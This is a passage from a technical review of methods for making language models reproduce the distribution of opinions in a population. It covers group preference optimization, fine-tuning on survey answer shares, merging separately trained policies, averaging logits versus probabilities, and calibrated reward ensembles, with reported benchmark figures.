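Because the group keeps changing, the transformer has to learn how a group's answers to some questions predict its answers to others. It can then predict a new group's answers from that group's context pairs alone, without further training. Adding the group's name to the input made the predictions slightly worse. With 80% of the US groups in training, the alignment score (1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.946 to 0.926. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the small transformer lacks the general knowledge to use an unfamiliar group's name.

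The formula adds up a separate term for each target because GPO assumes that the targets are independent given the context. This assumption is about a group's shares, not its members' opinions. If the context doesn't show whether a group is liberal or conservative, the errors on two new questions will probably be related, which GPO ignores. Zhao and colleagues also tried modelling the dependence and saw no noticeable improvement.

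The order of the context pairs shouldn't matter, because a group's answers to 15 questions carry the same information in any order. GPO guarantees this permutation invariance by omitting the position markers that transformers normally use. It joins each $x$ and $y$ into one token to keep the pair together, and lets each target use the context but not other targets. In one comparison, GPO scored 0.80 to 0.82, while an ordinary transformer with position markers scored 0.77 to 0.78.

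### How well GPO predicted new groups

The original tests covered 22 US demographic groups, using 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA, and 14 countries, using GlobalOpinionQA. Zhao and colleagues trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the rest. The embeddings came from Alpaca-7B or Llama2-13B-chat, both 2023 models that newer models have long since surpassed.

They compared GPO with seven alternatives:

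- giving every answer equal probability
- the unmodified language model
- a prompt naming the group
- a prompt with examples of the group's answer shares
- fine-tuning a separate model for each group
- training a separate reward model for each group
- in-context fine-tuning, which trains the language model itself to read one group's example shares and answer new questions for that group

GPO scored highest with both models. Its average score was 7.1% above that of in-context fine-tuning on the US groups, and 8.4% above the second-best method on the countries. In-context fine-tuning took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO. Some of the alternatives were easy to beat, since Llama2-13B-chat without any group information did worse than giving every answer the same probability.

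Two features of the test favoured GPO. Only GPO and in-context fine-tuning learned from other groups' answers, so their advantage over the per-group methods partly reflects extra data. The groups also answered the same questions, so GPO had already seen other groups' answers to the test questions. The test didn't include a baseline that predicts the average answer of the training groups, which might have done well.

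A later test of GPO on individuals was less favourable. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used GPO to predict which of two chatbot replies a user would prefer. With Llama 3 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, GPO was right 54% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model trained on many users' choices, without personalization, was right 62% to 71% of the time. Users typically supplied only a handful of conversations, and Ryan and colleagues deliberately kept comparisons on which their automatic judges disagreed. These results are weak evidence about predicting a group's survey answers, because those are averages over many people and much less noisy than one person's choices.

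GPO's successors mostly changed how it is trained. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) lets each group train the predictor on its own data and send only the updated parameters to a central server, which averages them, weighting each group by the size of its dataset. These weights are used only in training and, unlike mixture weights, don't combine the groups' predictions into an estimate for a whole population. PluralLLM's average alignment score on new countries was about 4% higher than with GPO's central training.

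### From predicted shares to written replies

GPO outputs a distribution over given answers, such as 62% "support" and 38% "oppose" for one group. This is enough to simulate a multiple-choice survey, but not to produce text. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to produce text using GPO but do not test them. The language model could write several replies and return the one GPO scores highest, or GPO could serve as the reward model in reinforcement learning.

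Picking the highest-scoring reply and training with reinforcement learning can both lose the distribution that GPO predicted. If supporting replies score 0.62 and opposing ones 0.38, picking the highest score returns a supporting reply whenever both kinds are available. Reinforcement learning also tends to favor the higher-scoring stance too strongly, as it does with any other reward. Drawing a stance from the predicted distribution before writing the reply, much as GDPO draws a belief, would keep the split.

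*APPA* (2026) avoids the problem differently, by changing what the reward measures. It rewards a policy for producing output similar to the distribution that a frozen PluralLLM predictor gives for each group. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small model, Gemma-2B-it, in a related way and compares methods of combining the groups' rewards. Its aim is to serve all the groups fairly, which is different from giving each answer as often as the population does.

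### Fine-tuning on survey distributions

A simpler approach is to put the group's name in the prompt and train the language model to give the right answer shares. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, built a dataset called SubPOP for this purpose. Its training part has 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with answer shares for 22 subpopulations. The loss is the KL divergence of the model's answer probabilities $p_\theta$ from the human shares $p_H$, averaged over questions $q$ and groups $g$:

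$$\mathbb{E}_{q,g}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_H(\cdot\mid q,g)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,g)\big)\big].$$

The method needs only published shares, not individual records, and a new group needs only a name, whereas GPO needs some of its answers.

Suh and colleagues tested four base models on OpinionQA, whose polls they had kept out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different institution runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, where lower is better.

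| Model | OpinionQA, prompt only | OpinionQA, fine-tuned | GSS, prompt only | GSS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Assigning equal probability to every answer would score 0.178 on OpinionQA, so naming the group in a prompt barely helped Llama-2-7B. Training helped every model, and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model did better than a prompted one ten times its size. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) also reports consistent gains from simple supervision across several datasets, models and ways of obtaining the distribution.

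The fine-tuned models were still well short of the best achievable score. Resampling the human respondents gives an average distance of 0.031 on OpinionQA, which is the error from surveying a limited number of people. Suh and colleagues measure improvement as the percentage by which training narrows the gap between the prompted model and this human baseline. For Llama-2-7B, training narrowed the gap by 38% to 54% across the 22 groups, and by 47% on average. The distance itself fell by 39%.

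More data would probably help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07.

### Groups missing from the training data

Training closed nearly as much of the gap for groups missing from SubPOP's training data as for groups included in it. For Llama-2-7B, it closed 43% of the gap on average for the missing groups, and about 45% for the four age groups, although the training data contained no answer shares by age. A general improvement in answering survey questions could explain part of this, so Suh and colleagues checked whether the model responded to the group label. They trained on only two education levels, but the fine-tuned model's predictions for six levels differed from one another in roughly the way real answers do.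 The prompted base model's predictions did not.

The "unseen" groups were only partly unseen, because demographic groups overlap. The model never trained on Americans over 65 as a group, but some of the women, Republicans and Protestants whose answers it learned from were over 65. Training closed the least of the gap for people whose race was "other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%). Suh and colleagues suspect that people in the "other" category are too diverse for the model to infer their answers from those of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans.

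Countries don't share members, so they provide a cleaner test. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same training loss on the World Values Survey. They trained on 46 countries and held back the eight African countries in the survey, a group of middle-income countries and a block of questions. The table gives the scores for Llama3-8B-Instruct, which are one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so higher is better.

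| Test | Prompt only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.881 |
| New middle-income countries, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.890 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 |
| New African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 |
| New middle-income countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.784 |

New questions were much harder for this model than new countries, and on new questions it made no difference whether the country was familiar. The two Vicuna models and the base version of Llama 3 showed the same pattern. Cao and colleagues describe the pattern as general, but the three distilled Qwen models didn't show it consistently on this measure.

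A likely reason is that people in different countries often answer a question in similar ways. A model trained on 46 countries' answers can predict much of a 47th country's distribution without any information about that country. Cao and colleagues tested this by replacing the country in each test prompt with another chosen at random. The average score of the fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct fell only from 0.823 to 0.786, compared with 0.613 before fine-tuning. The model thus kept about four-fifths of its gain with the wrong country in the prompt. Across the seven models, this share ranged from about half to nine-tenths.

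Cao and colleagues found that their models' predictions varied less between countries than real answers do, both before and after training. This matters for a mixture, because reweighting components that are too similar barely changes the result. Training also helped most on questions that had already been asked, where gains are least useful because researchers mostly want to simulate answers to new questions.

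### Small groups and disagreement within groups

Surveys give the least reliable training targets for small groups. Hindus and Muslims each made up less than 1% of respondents in one Pew survey that Suh and colleagues cite. Of the 22 groups in the training data, training closed the smallest share of the gap for these two, about 38%. Resampling Hindu respondents gives a distance of 0.079, compared with 0.016 for Democrats. SubPOP gives every group the same number of training examples, so the noisy Hindu targets count as much in the loss as the more precise Democratic ones.

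Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, test whether this kind of training produces more accurate estimates than the survey data used for training. They drew samples of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents from five large surveys, trained on each sample, and treated the full survey as the truth. Models trained with the method of SubPOP and Cao and colleagues came closer to the truth than the raw sample did for only 48% to 63% of the subgroups, depending on the survey. The model therefore added little to the existing results for questions already included in a survey.

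Their own method adds a second stage, which learns how answers shift when one attribute changes. Suppose a survey includes only 12 rural women over 65 with a degree. The method estimates the difference between rural and urban answers from many pairs of subgroups that differ only in this respect, then uses it to adjust the prediction for the small subgroup. The adjusted predictions beat the raw sample for 94% to 99% of subgroups. With Qwen3-4B, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.135 for the raw sample, 0.121 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.106 with the second stage. The method assumes that an attribute has about the same effect regardless of a person's other attributes, which won't always hold. Its gains were also smaller for new populations than for new questions, perhaps because the shifts differ between populations.

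The training target determines how much disagreement within a group the model can reproduce. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only on each group's most common answer, its distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, barely better than the 0.173 from prompting. Training on the share of the group that chose each answer reduced the distance to 0.106. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) nevertheless uses the most common answer, building preference pairs in which a reply for that answer is always preferred to a reply for any other. If 62% of a group supports the fireworks ban, every such pair favours support, and the views of the other 38% appear only as rejected replies. The paper uses a question for a group only if more than 30 members answered it. This helps to identify the majority view, but with about 30 respondents, a 62% share still has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

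*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of language models in social research, notes that the field has no standard benchmark for variation within groups. Scoring a model on the share of a group that gives each answer measures part of this variation, but not whether simulated members combine answers to different questions realistically.

### Adding the groups together

To estimate a whole population's opinions, a researcher averages the group predictions, weighted by population share. The groups must cover everyone exactly once, which SubPOP's 22 groups do not. A Protestant woman in the South belongs to at least three of them, while Democrats and Republicans together leave out about a third of Pew's respondents. The researcher must choose one division, such as men and women or the four regions, and prompt the model for any missing groups. Different divisions should give the same population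 estimate, but the training loss does not enforce this. Finer groups, such as Protestant women in the South, would require accurate predictions for intersections, which Suh and colleagues leave as an open question.

Their results do put a limit on the error, because the Wasserstein distance of a weighted sum, like total variation, is never larger than the weighted average of the groups' distances. The fine-tuned Llama-3-70B had a distance of 0.083 for men and 0.087 for women, so with correct weights its distance for men and women combined would be about 0.085 at most. The true error could be close to this limit, because the model's errors on a question will often be in the same direction for both sexes.

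Zhao and colleagues, Suh and colleagues and Cao and colleagues all score each group or country separately and then average the scores. None of them combines the predictions for each group and compares the result with the whole population. *AlignSurvey* (2025) makes a related comparison. It fine-tunes three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict individual respondents' answers, then compares the distribution of the combined predictions with that of the real group.

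*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a weighted sum of groups, but it represents the groups by prompting models instead of training them. For each question, the system divides a country by age, gender and other relevant attributes, and has a model write several different perspectives for each group. Another model gives an answer distribution for each perspective. The system averages these distributions within each group and then across groups. The test covered 28,763 combinations of country and question from GlobalOpinionQA.

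Weighting groups by their population shares did slightly worse than weighting them equally. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the Jensen–Shannon distance from the country's real answers was 0.275 with population weights and 0.268 with equal weights, and equal weights also did better with the other three models. If the group predictions and population weights were both accurate, equal weights could not do better, so at least one of them must be wrong. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for groups with larger weights. The weights are also approximate, because the system multiplies the shares for separate attributes as if they were independent. The result is therefore a reason to check the group predictions and weights, but it does not justify ignoring population shares.

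The same work compares the groups with individual survey records, which can show whether subgroup errors cancel out in an accurate national total. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and equal weights, the average distance was 0.211 for countries and 0.267 for subgroups, so the national totals were somewhat more accurate than the subgroups. Writing several perspectives per group instead of one, to represent disagreement within the group, reduced the error by about 30% for both countries and subgroups.

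Wu and colleagues also retrained four models with the method of Cao and colleagues and tested them on new questions. On Mistral-7B, the trained model predicted countries' answers much better than the prompted groups did, with a distance of 0.217 against 0.292. On the other three models, the prompted groups did better. The trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.539, worse than the 0.394 it scored when simply told the country. Cao and colleagues had found gains on all seven of their models, so Qwen's poor result probably reflects a failed training run more than a limit of the method. Even so, survey training doesn't reliably beat a careful set of prompts. The retrained models predicted each country as a whole, so the comparison also doesn't show how well a weighted sum of trained subgroups would do.

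## Merging separately trained policies or drawing one at random

GPO and survey fine-tuning make one model answer for many groups. A developer can instead train a separate policy for each viewpoint and then combine them. Parameter merging averages the policies' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to make one new model. The developer can also keep the policies separate and draw one at random for each simulated respondent. These two methods can produce very different answer shares from the same trained policies.

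### Rewarded soups

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes one copy of a model for each of several rewards, such as one that favours complete summaries and one that favours factual ones. If the copies have parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, a soup is the model with parameters $\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$, where the weights $\lambda_i$ sum to one. Changing the weights changes the trade-off between the rewards without new training, whereas the standard alternative, multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), trains a new policy for every trade-off. The term "soup" comes from *Model soups* (2022), which averaged models fine-tuned for one task with different training settings.

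A neural network is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good models could easily be a bad one. Rame and colleagues rely on an empirical regularity called linear mode connectivity: models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually stay close enough together that the models between them also work. For rewards $R_k$, their version of the condition is

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\ \ge\ \sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

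The experiments used LLaMA-7B, among other models. On summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, soups made from two training runs offered about the same range of trade-offs as a series of multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) runs.

### Personalized Soups

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to conflicting preferences. It uses three opposed pairs: answers for a primary-school pupil or for a PhD student in the field, concise or thorough answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers.

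Jang and colleagues had Tulu-30B write pairs of replies to 10,000 prompts to suit a given preference, and GPT-4 chose the reply that matched the preference better. They trained reward models on these choices, then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train one copy of the smaller Tulu-7B for each preference. When a user asks for a simple, thorough and friendly answer, the system averages the parameters of the three matching policies.

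The main advantage is that the method requires less training. With $n$ opposed pairs, users can ask for $2^n$ combinations, but the method trains only $2n$ policies. The reduction is small with three pairs, which need six policies for eight combinations, but ten pairs would need only 20 policies for 1,024 combinations.

Jang and colleagues compared the soups with a single policy trained on every combination of preferences, which were given in its prompt. Adding a sassy and a sarcastic style raised the number of combinations from 8 to 16. The soups needed two more policies, while the prompted policy had to be trained again on all 16 combinations. The soups then won 59% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4, excluding ties.

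The main evaluation used 50 open-ended prompts and the original eight combinations. A judge compared two methods' replies on each of the three requested preferences, and the method that did better overall won. The table gives win rates, excluding ties. Each method's average covers all five of its opponents, including ordinary RLHF and plain prompting.

| Judge | Soups, average | Prompted policy, average | Soups against prompted policy |
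|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| Human crowdworkers | 55.3% | 58.7% | 43.8% |

Human judges and GPT-4 disagree about which method is better, and both head-to-head results are fairly close to a tie. The standard error is about four percentage points for the human judges, because only 153 of their 240 comparisons had a winner, and about three for GPT-4, which had 328 decided comparisons. Jang and colleagues also used the same 50 prompts to choose which version of each trained policy to test, which may inflate the trained methods' results.

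Neither test measures agreement with a population. The judges assessed whether a reply suited one person who had stated three wishes, not whether a set of replies contained each view as often as the public holds it. Each combination also takes one preference from each pair, so the experiment never merged a friendly policy with an unfriendly one. Simulating a divided public this way would require merging such opposites.

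### Averaging probabilities, logits and parameters

Suppose two personas answer a question with the options "for", "neutral" and "against". The first gives these options probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the second gives them 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. If each persona represents half the population, the correct answer shares are the averages of the two personas' probabilities: 45.5%, 9% and 45.5%.

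Logits are the scores that a softmax converts into probabilities, and each one equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant. Averaging the logits is therefore equivalent to taking the geometric mean of each answer's two probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one. "For" and "against" each have a geometric mean of $\sqrt{0.90\times0.01}\approx0.095$, and "neutral" has one of 0.09. The three means add up to only 0.28, so rescaling multiplies each by about 3.6 and raises the neutral share to 32%.

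| Operation and weights | For | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probabilities, 50–50 | 45.5% | 9% | 45.5% |
| Average logits, 50–50 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| Average probabilities, 70–30 | 63% | 9% | 28% |
| Average logits, 70–30 | 64% | 25% | 11% |

A geometric mean is small if either number is small, so averaging the logits favors answers that both personas sometimes give. In the 70–30 case, it cuts the minority's answer from 28% to 11%. Changing the weights would not help with an evenly divided public, because "for" and "against" get equal shares only with equal weights, which make the neutral share 32%. The distortion is worse when the personas are more decided. If each gave the opposing answer only 0.1% of the time and the neutral answer 9.9%, averaging their logits equally would produce 62% neutral answers.

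Averaging parameters is a third operation, and its result depends on the network. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. An attention layer multiplies two sets of parameters together, so reversing the sign of both sets leaves the model's output unchanged. If a developer averages the original model with the sign-reversed one, both sets become zero, even though the two models behave identically.

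Fine-tuning from a shared starting point makes such an accident unlikely, but the result still depends on how the policies are averaged. Jang and colleagues trained their policies with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which stores the change to a large parameter matrix as the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that averaging the products and averaging the factors give different models. For two equally weighted adapters, averaging the products keeps half of each adapter's change, while averaging the factors first keeps a quarter of each and adds cross terms that multiply one adapter's $B$ by the other's $A$.

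### When a soup behaves like averaged logits

Shi and colleagues point out that merging is exactly the same as averaging logits if the policies differ only in a linear last layer. The earlier layers then turn a prompt into the same vector $h$ in every policy, and policy $i$ computes its logits as $W_ih$. Since $\big(\sum_i\lambda_iW_i\big)h=\sum_i\lambda_i(W_ih)$, averaging the matrices averages the logits. The two personas above would merge into a model that is neutral 32% of the time.

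When other layers differ too, the match is only approximate. Let $f(\theta)$ be the logits for some prompt and $\bar\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$ the merged parameters. Close to $\bar\theta$,

$$f(\theta_i)\approx f(\bar\theta)+\nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_i-\bar\theta).$$

The gradient terms cancel in the weighted average over $i$ because the deviations from $\bar\theta$ average to zero. So $f(\bar\theta)\approx\sum_i\lambda_if(\theta_i)$, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the policies.

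Rame and colleagues use this argument for predictions in general, and it works for probabilities as well as logits. If the policies are close enough, averaging their parameters, logits or probabilities gives about the same result, but policies that close also give nearly the same answers. When two personas are strongly opposed, the merged model can't match both the averaged logits and the averaged probabilities. The averaged logits are the better first guess at its output, because a softmax can turn modest changes in logits into large changes in probability. The logits may therefore still be roughly linear in the parameters when the probabilities no longer are.

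The approximation is harder to trust when preferences conflict sharply. Rame and colleagues expect soups to do worse with fully opposed rewards, because training on such rewards pushes the parameters further apart. In their image-generation experiments, results got worse when they added a reward that conflicted with image quality.

Experiments on image classifiers also show that the operations aren't interchangeable. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and reordered their neurons to line them up. As they moved the parameters from one network towards the other, accuracy first rose slightly, then fell towards the midpoint. Combining parameter averaging with logit averaging was more accurate than logit averaging alone. Soups start from a shared model, so their accuracy may not fall at the midpoint.

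### One person with mixed wishes or a divided public

Averaging logits is the right operation for a different problem. Suppose policy $i$ is the exact solution of RLHF for reward $r_i$, so that $\pi_i(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_i(y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ multiplies the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues use the fact that

$$\prod_i\pi_i(y)^{\lambda_i}\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i\lambda_ir_i(y)\Big).$$

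The left side is what averaging the logits produces. The right side is the best policy for one person whose reward is the weighted sum of all the rewards. Someone who wants an answer to be both concise and friendly has a reward of this kind, and a reply that is fairly concise and fairly friendly suits them. But when the public is split over a fireworks ban, few people want a partial ban, so a compromise answer would match few people's opinions.

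A soup can satisfy linear mode connectivity by making the same kind of compromise. The right side of the inequality is the average reward from drawing one policy at random with probabilities $\lambda_i$, so the condition holds when a soup earns at least as much as a random draw on every reward. Suppose each persona scores its own answer 1, a neutral answer 0.6 and the opposing answer 0. A random draw between the two personas' policies earns 0.51 on each persona's scale, while the policy with averaged logits earns 0.53. A developer who compared them by reward would therefore prefer the averaged policy, even though its answer shares have a total variation distance of 0.23 from the public's.

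Shi and colleagues built a decoding method that combines the policies' logits at each token. With three policies trained from Llama-2-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, it earned 12.8% more reward overall than a rewarded soup when the three goals had equal weight. They also prove that, with the usual KL penalty, there are cases where no average of the parameters gives the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) restates the theorem and includes Personalized Soups among the methods it covers. The decoding method is no better suited than merging to simulating a population, because it picks the highest-scoring token at each step and so would give every simulated respondent the same answer.

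A single reward model can favour compromise without merging. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks replies in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 45.5% of people rank "for" first, then "neutral", then "against", another 45.5% rank them in reverse, and the remaining 9% put "neutral" first and split evenly on the rest. "Neutral" then beats each of the other answers by 54.5% to 45.5% and gets the highest reward, though only 9% of people rank it first. If the starting policy gives all three answers equal probability and training raises those odds to the tenth power, the trained policy answers "neutral" 75% of the time.

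Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly treats conflict as a trade-off to manage. *Merge and Guide* (2025) distinguishes merging different skills, where interference is often mild, from merging conflicting objectives. Its goal for conflicting objectives is a Pareto front, a set of models in which none can be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026), too, no single merge is expected to be best on every objective.

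Other papers try to improve the merged model itself. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025), which merges models trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, describes methods that keep only selected parts of each model's change from the base model. *CoMerge* (2026) reports that plain averaging often produces illogical replies or clashing styles, and uses such replies as negative examples when choosing the merging weights.

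These methods can produce better compromises, and a Pareto front lets different users choose different ones. But each model on the front is still a single compromise, and a population simulator must reproduce the disagreement within the population.

### Drawing one policy

If the system draws policy $i$ with probability $w_i$ and takes the whole reply from it, the answer shares are exactly the weighted average of the policies' probabilities, just as with prompted personas. For the two opposed personas, the neutral share stays at 9%. Generating a reply takes no more computation than with a soup, because only one policy runs, whereas combining logits requires running every policy at every token. The developer must store all the policies, though adapters such as LoRA take much less space than full copies.

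The policy has to be drawn before the reply begins and used for the whole reply. Averaging the policies' next-token probabilities with fixed weights would amount to drawing a new policy for every token, so a reply that began by praising the fireworks ban could end by condemning it.

This design needs a set of policies and the right weights. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn both from preference data without knowing who gave which judgment or which groups people belong to. They fit several reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that sum to one. For a prompt $x$ and two replies, the share of the ensemble that prefers the first is

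$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2)=\sum_j\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Let $p^*$ be the share of people who prefer the first reply. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average of $(\hat p-p^*)^2$, over prompts and pairs of replies from the base policy, is at most $\varepsilon$. If 62% of people prefer a reply that supports the fireworks ban to one that opposes it, the reward functions that agree with them should have a total weight of about 0.62.

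An ensemble with one reward function for every person would be perfectly calibrated but far too large. Halpern and colleagues prove that about $1/\varepsilon$ functions are enough, however large the population. The proof imagines drawing $k$ people at random and giving each one's reward function a weight of $1/k$. For any pair of replies, the expected squared error is then

$$\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{k}\ \le\ \frac{1}{4k},$$

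as in an opinion poll of $k$ people. At least one set of $k$ people must do as well as the average set, so an ensemble of size $1/(4\varepsilon)$, rounded up, exists. A typical error of ten percentage points ($\varepsilon=0.01$) takes at most 25 reward functions, and five points takes at most 100.

The result doesn't give a method for finding the ensemble, because nobody observes people's complete reward functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard, even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of every $p^*$, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

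Another theorem limits the total weight of outliers, which are reward functions that disagree with people unusually often and that a developer may want to remove. A function is an outlier if it disagrees with people more than $\beta$ times as often as the best possible function, plus a margin, where $\beta$ is at least 2. The outliers' total weight is at most $1/(\beta-1)$. This limit is of little use for divided populations. In MultiPref, one of the paper's datasets, the majority's share averages 63%, so even the best function disagrees with at least 37% of judgments. No function could disagree three times as often, and at $\beta=2$ the limit on the outliers' weight is 100%.

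### Testing the ensembles

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one reward function at a time. They train the first to match the share of people who preferred each reply, instead of only the majority's choice. They train each later function on the remaining error, then readjust all the weights. They fitted eight functions, all based on Llama-3-8B, to each of four datasets, three with human judgments and one with automatic scores.

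On new prompts, two to four reward functions matched the observed shares better than any single deterministic function could, and the gains levelled off at about six. A single deterministic function is a weak baseline because it always picks the same reply, so its squared error on a 62–38 split is at least $0.38^2\approx0.14$. A single Bradley–Terry reward model can represent that split exactly. The experiment supports using several fixed viewpoints instead of one, but it doesn't show that several policies reproduce a population better than one policy trained to be calibrated.

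A developer can turn the ensemble into a mixture of policies by fine-tuning one policy on each reward function and drawing policy $j$ with probability $\alpha_j$. Users could also pick a policy themselves, or a single reply could include views from several policies.

Calibrated reward functions don't guarantee calibrated policies, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. After training on $r_j$, the probability that a policy gives $y_1$, if it gives one of the two replies, is

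$$\sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(r_j(y_1)-r_j(y_2)\big)+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ again multiplies the KL penalty. Suppose the starting policy is even-handed and every reward function scores its preferred reply 1 higher. With $\beta=1$, each policy takes its own side only 73% of the time, so the mixture supports the ban in 0.62 × 0.73 + 0.38 × 0.27 ≈ 56% of replies. With $\beta=0.1$, each policy almost always takes its own side and the mixture reaches 62%. The strong optimization that makes a single policy exaggerate the majority's view makes this mixture more accurate, because the weights carry the disagreement.

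Instead of fine-tuning the policies to test this, Halpern and colleagues used each reward function to rank 100 replies to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed clearly between functions. This is evidence that the viewpoints are distinct, but it doesn't measure how often the drawn policies would give each answer.

Pairwise data also limits what any such ensemble can recover. The two cities in the earlier example have the same pairwise splits but different favourites, so an ensemble that copies the first city's rankings is perfectly pairwise calibrated for the second. But if each policy names its top-ranked project, the mixture never chooses the bus lane, the favourite of half the second city, and its total variation distance from that city's distribution of favourites is 0.5. Halpern and colleagues note that avoiding such errors would take richer data, such as full rankings or people's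 favourites from larger sets of replies.

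## Which design reproduces the population's answers more accurately

Researchers can evaluate a single policy, a set of prompted personas or an ensemble of trained policies equally well by counting answers and comparing the shares with a survey. Few experiments compare a single policy with a persona mixture this way while holding everything else fixed. Those that come close suggest that the choice of model and the method of getting a distribution out of it matter more than the choice between the two designs.

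### What a fair comparison needs

Both designs should run on the same model and get the same number of draws, because smaller samples add more error. On a question whose five answers are equally popular, even a perfect simulator's answers would have a total variation distance from the population's of about 0.08 after 100 draws and 0.24 after ten. The mixture should draw its personas in their true proportions, so that errors in the weights aren't mistaken for errors in the personas.

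The single policy also needs a suitable prompt. Prompting it to answer as a "typical" citizen encourages the most common answer, but a simulated survey needs the answer of a randomly chosen citizen. Abels and colleagues compared their value personas with prompts for a typical human and for a typical person from a given country, so the wording of those prompts may explain part of the personas' advantage.

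The experiment by Fröhling and colleagues is the closest to a fair test. They asked the model each question without a persona as many times as the survey had participants, then compared the answers with those from personas based on real participants. On average, the personas came closer to the real distribution. However, their personas could include a participant's answers to related questions, which gave the mixture information about the population that the single policy lacked. This is an advantage of the design, but a researcher could also summarize the same survey records in a single policy's prompt, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

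Personas may help mainly because a post-trained model without one uses so few of the available answers. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a six-item psychological questionnaire with five answer categories. Without a persona, the model chose the middle category 60% of the time and never used the second or fourth. The entropy of its answers, which measures how spread out they are, averaged 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for real people and a possible maximum of 2.32. When each prompt included a real person's answers to a different questionnaire, entropy rose to 2.01 bits. Raising the temperature never had a comparable effect. The rise in entropy doesn't show that the answers were spread over the right categories.

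The available evidence suggests that, for prompted post-trained models, a persona mixture reproduces the population's answers more accurately than a single policy. It provides little information about a single policy trained to match the population, and even the better of two prompted designs can be inaccurate.

### One hundred personas, one hundred questions

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested silicon sampling on 100 OpinionQA questions with five ordered answers. The researchers drew 100 personas from the joint distribution of race, sex, age, education, income and party among Pew respondents. GPT-4o then answered each question once as each persona, at a temperature of 1. The average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.46. The distance was 0.22 when they instead asked GPT-4o, in one call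 without personas, to state the share of people who would choose each answer.

An error of 0.46 is large. Giving every option equal probability had an error of 0.363 in Meister and colleagues' benchmark, which used different questions.

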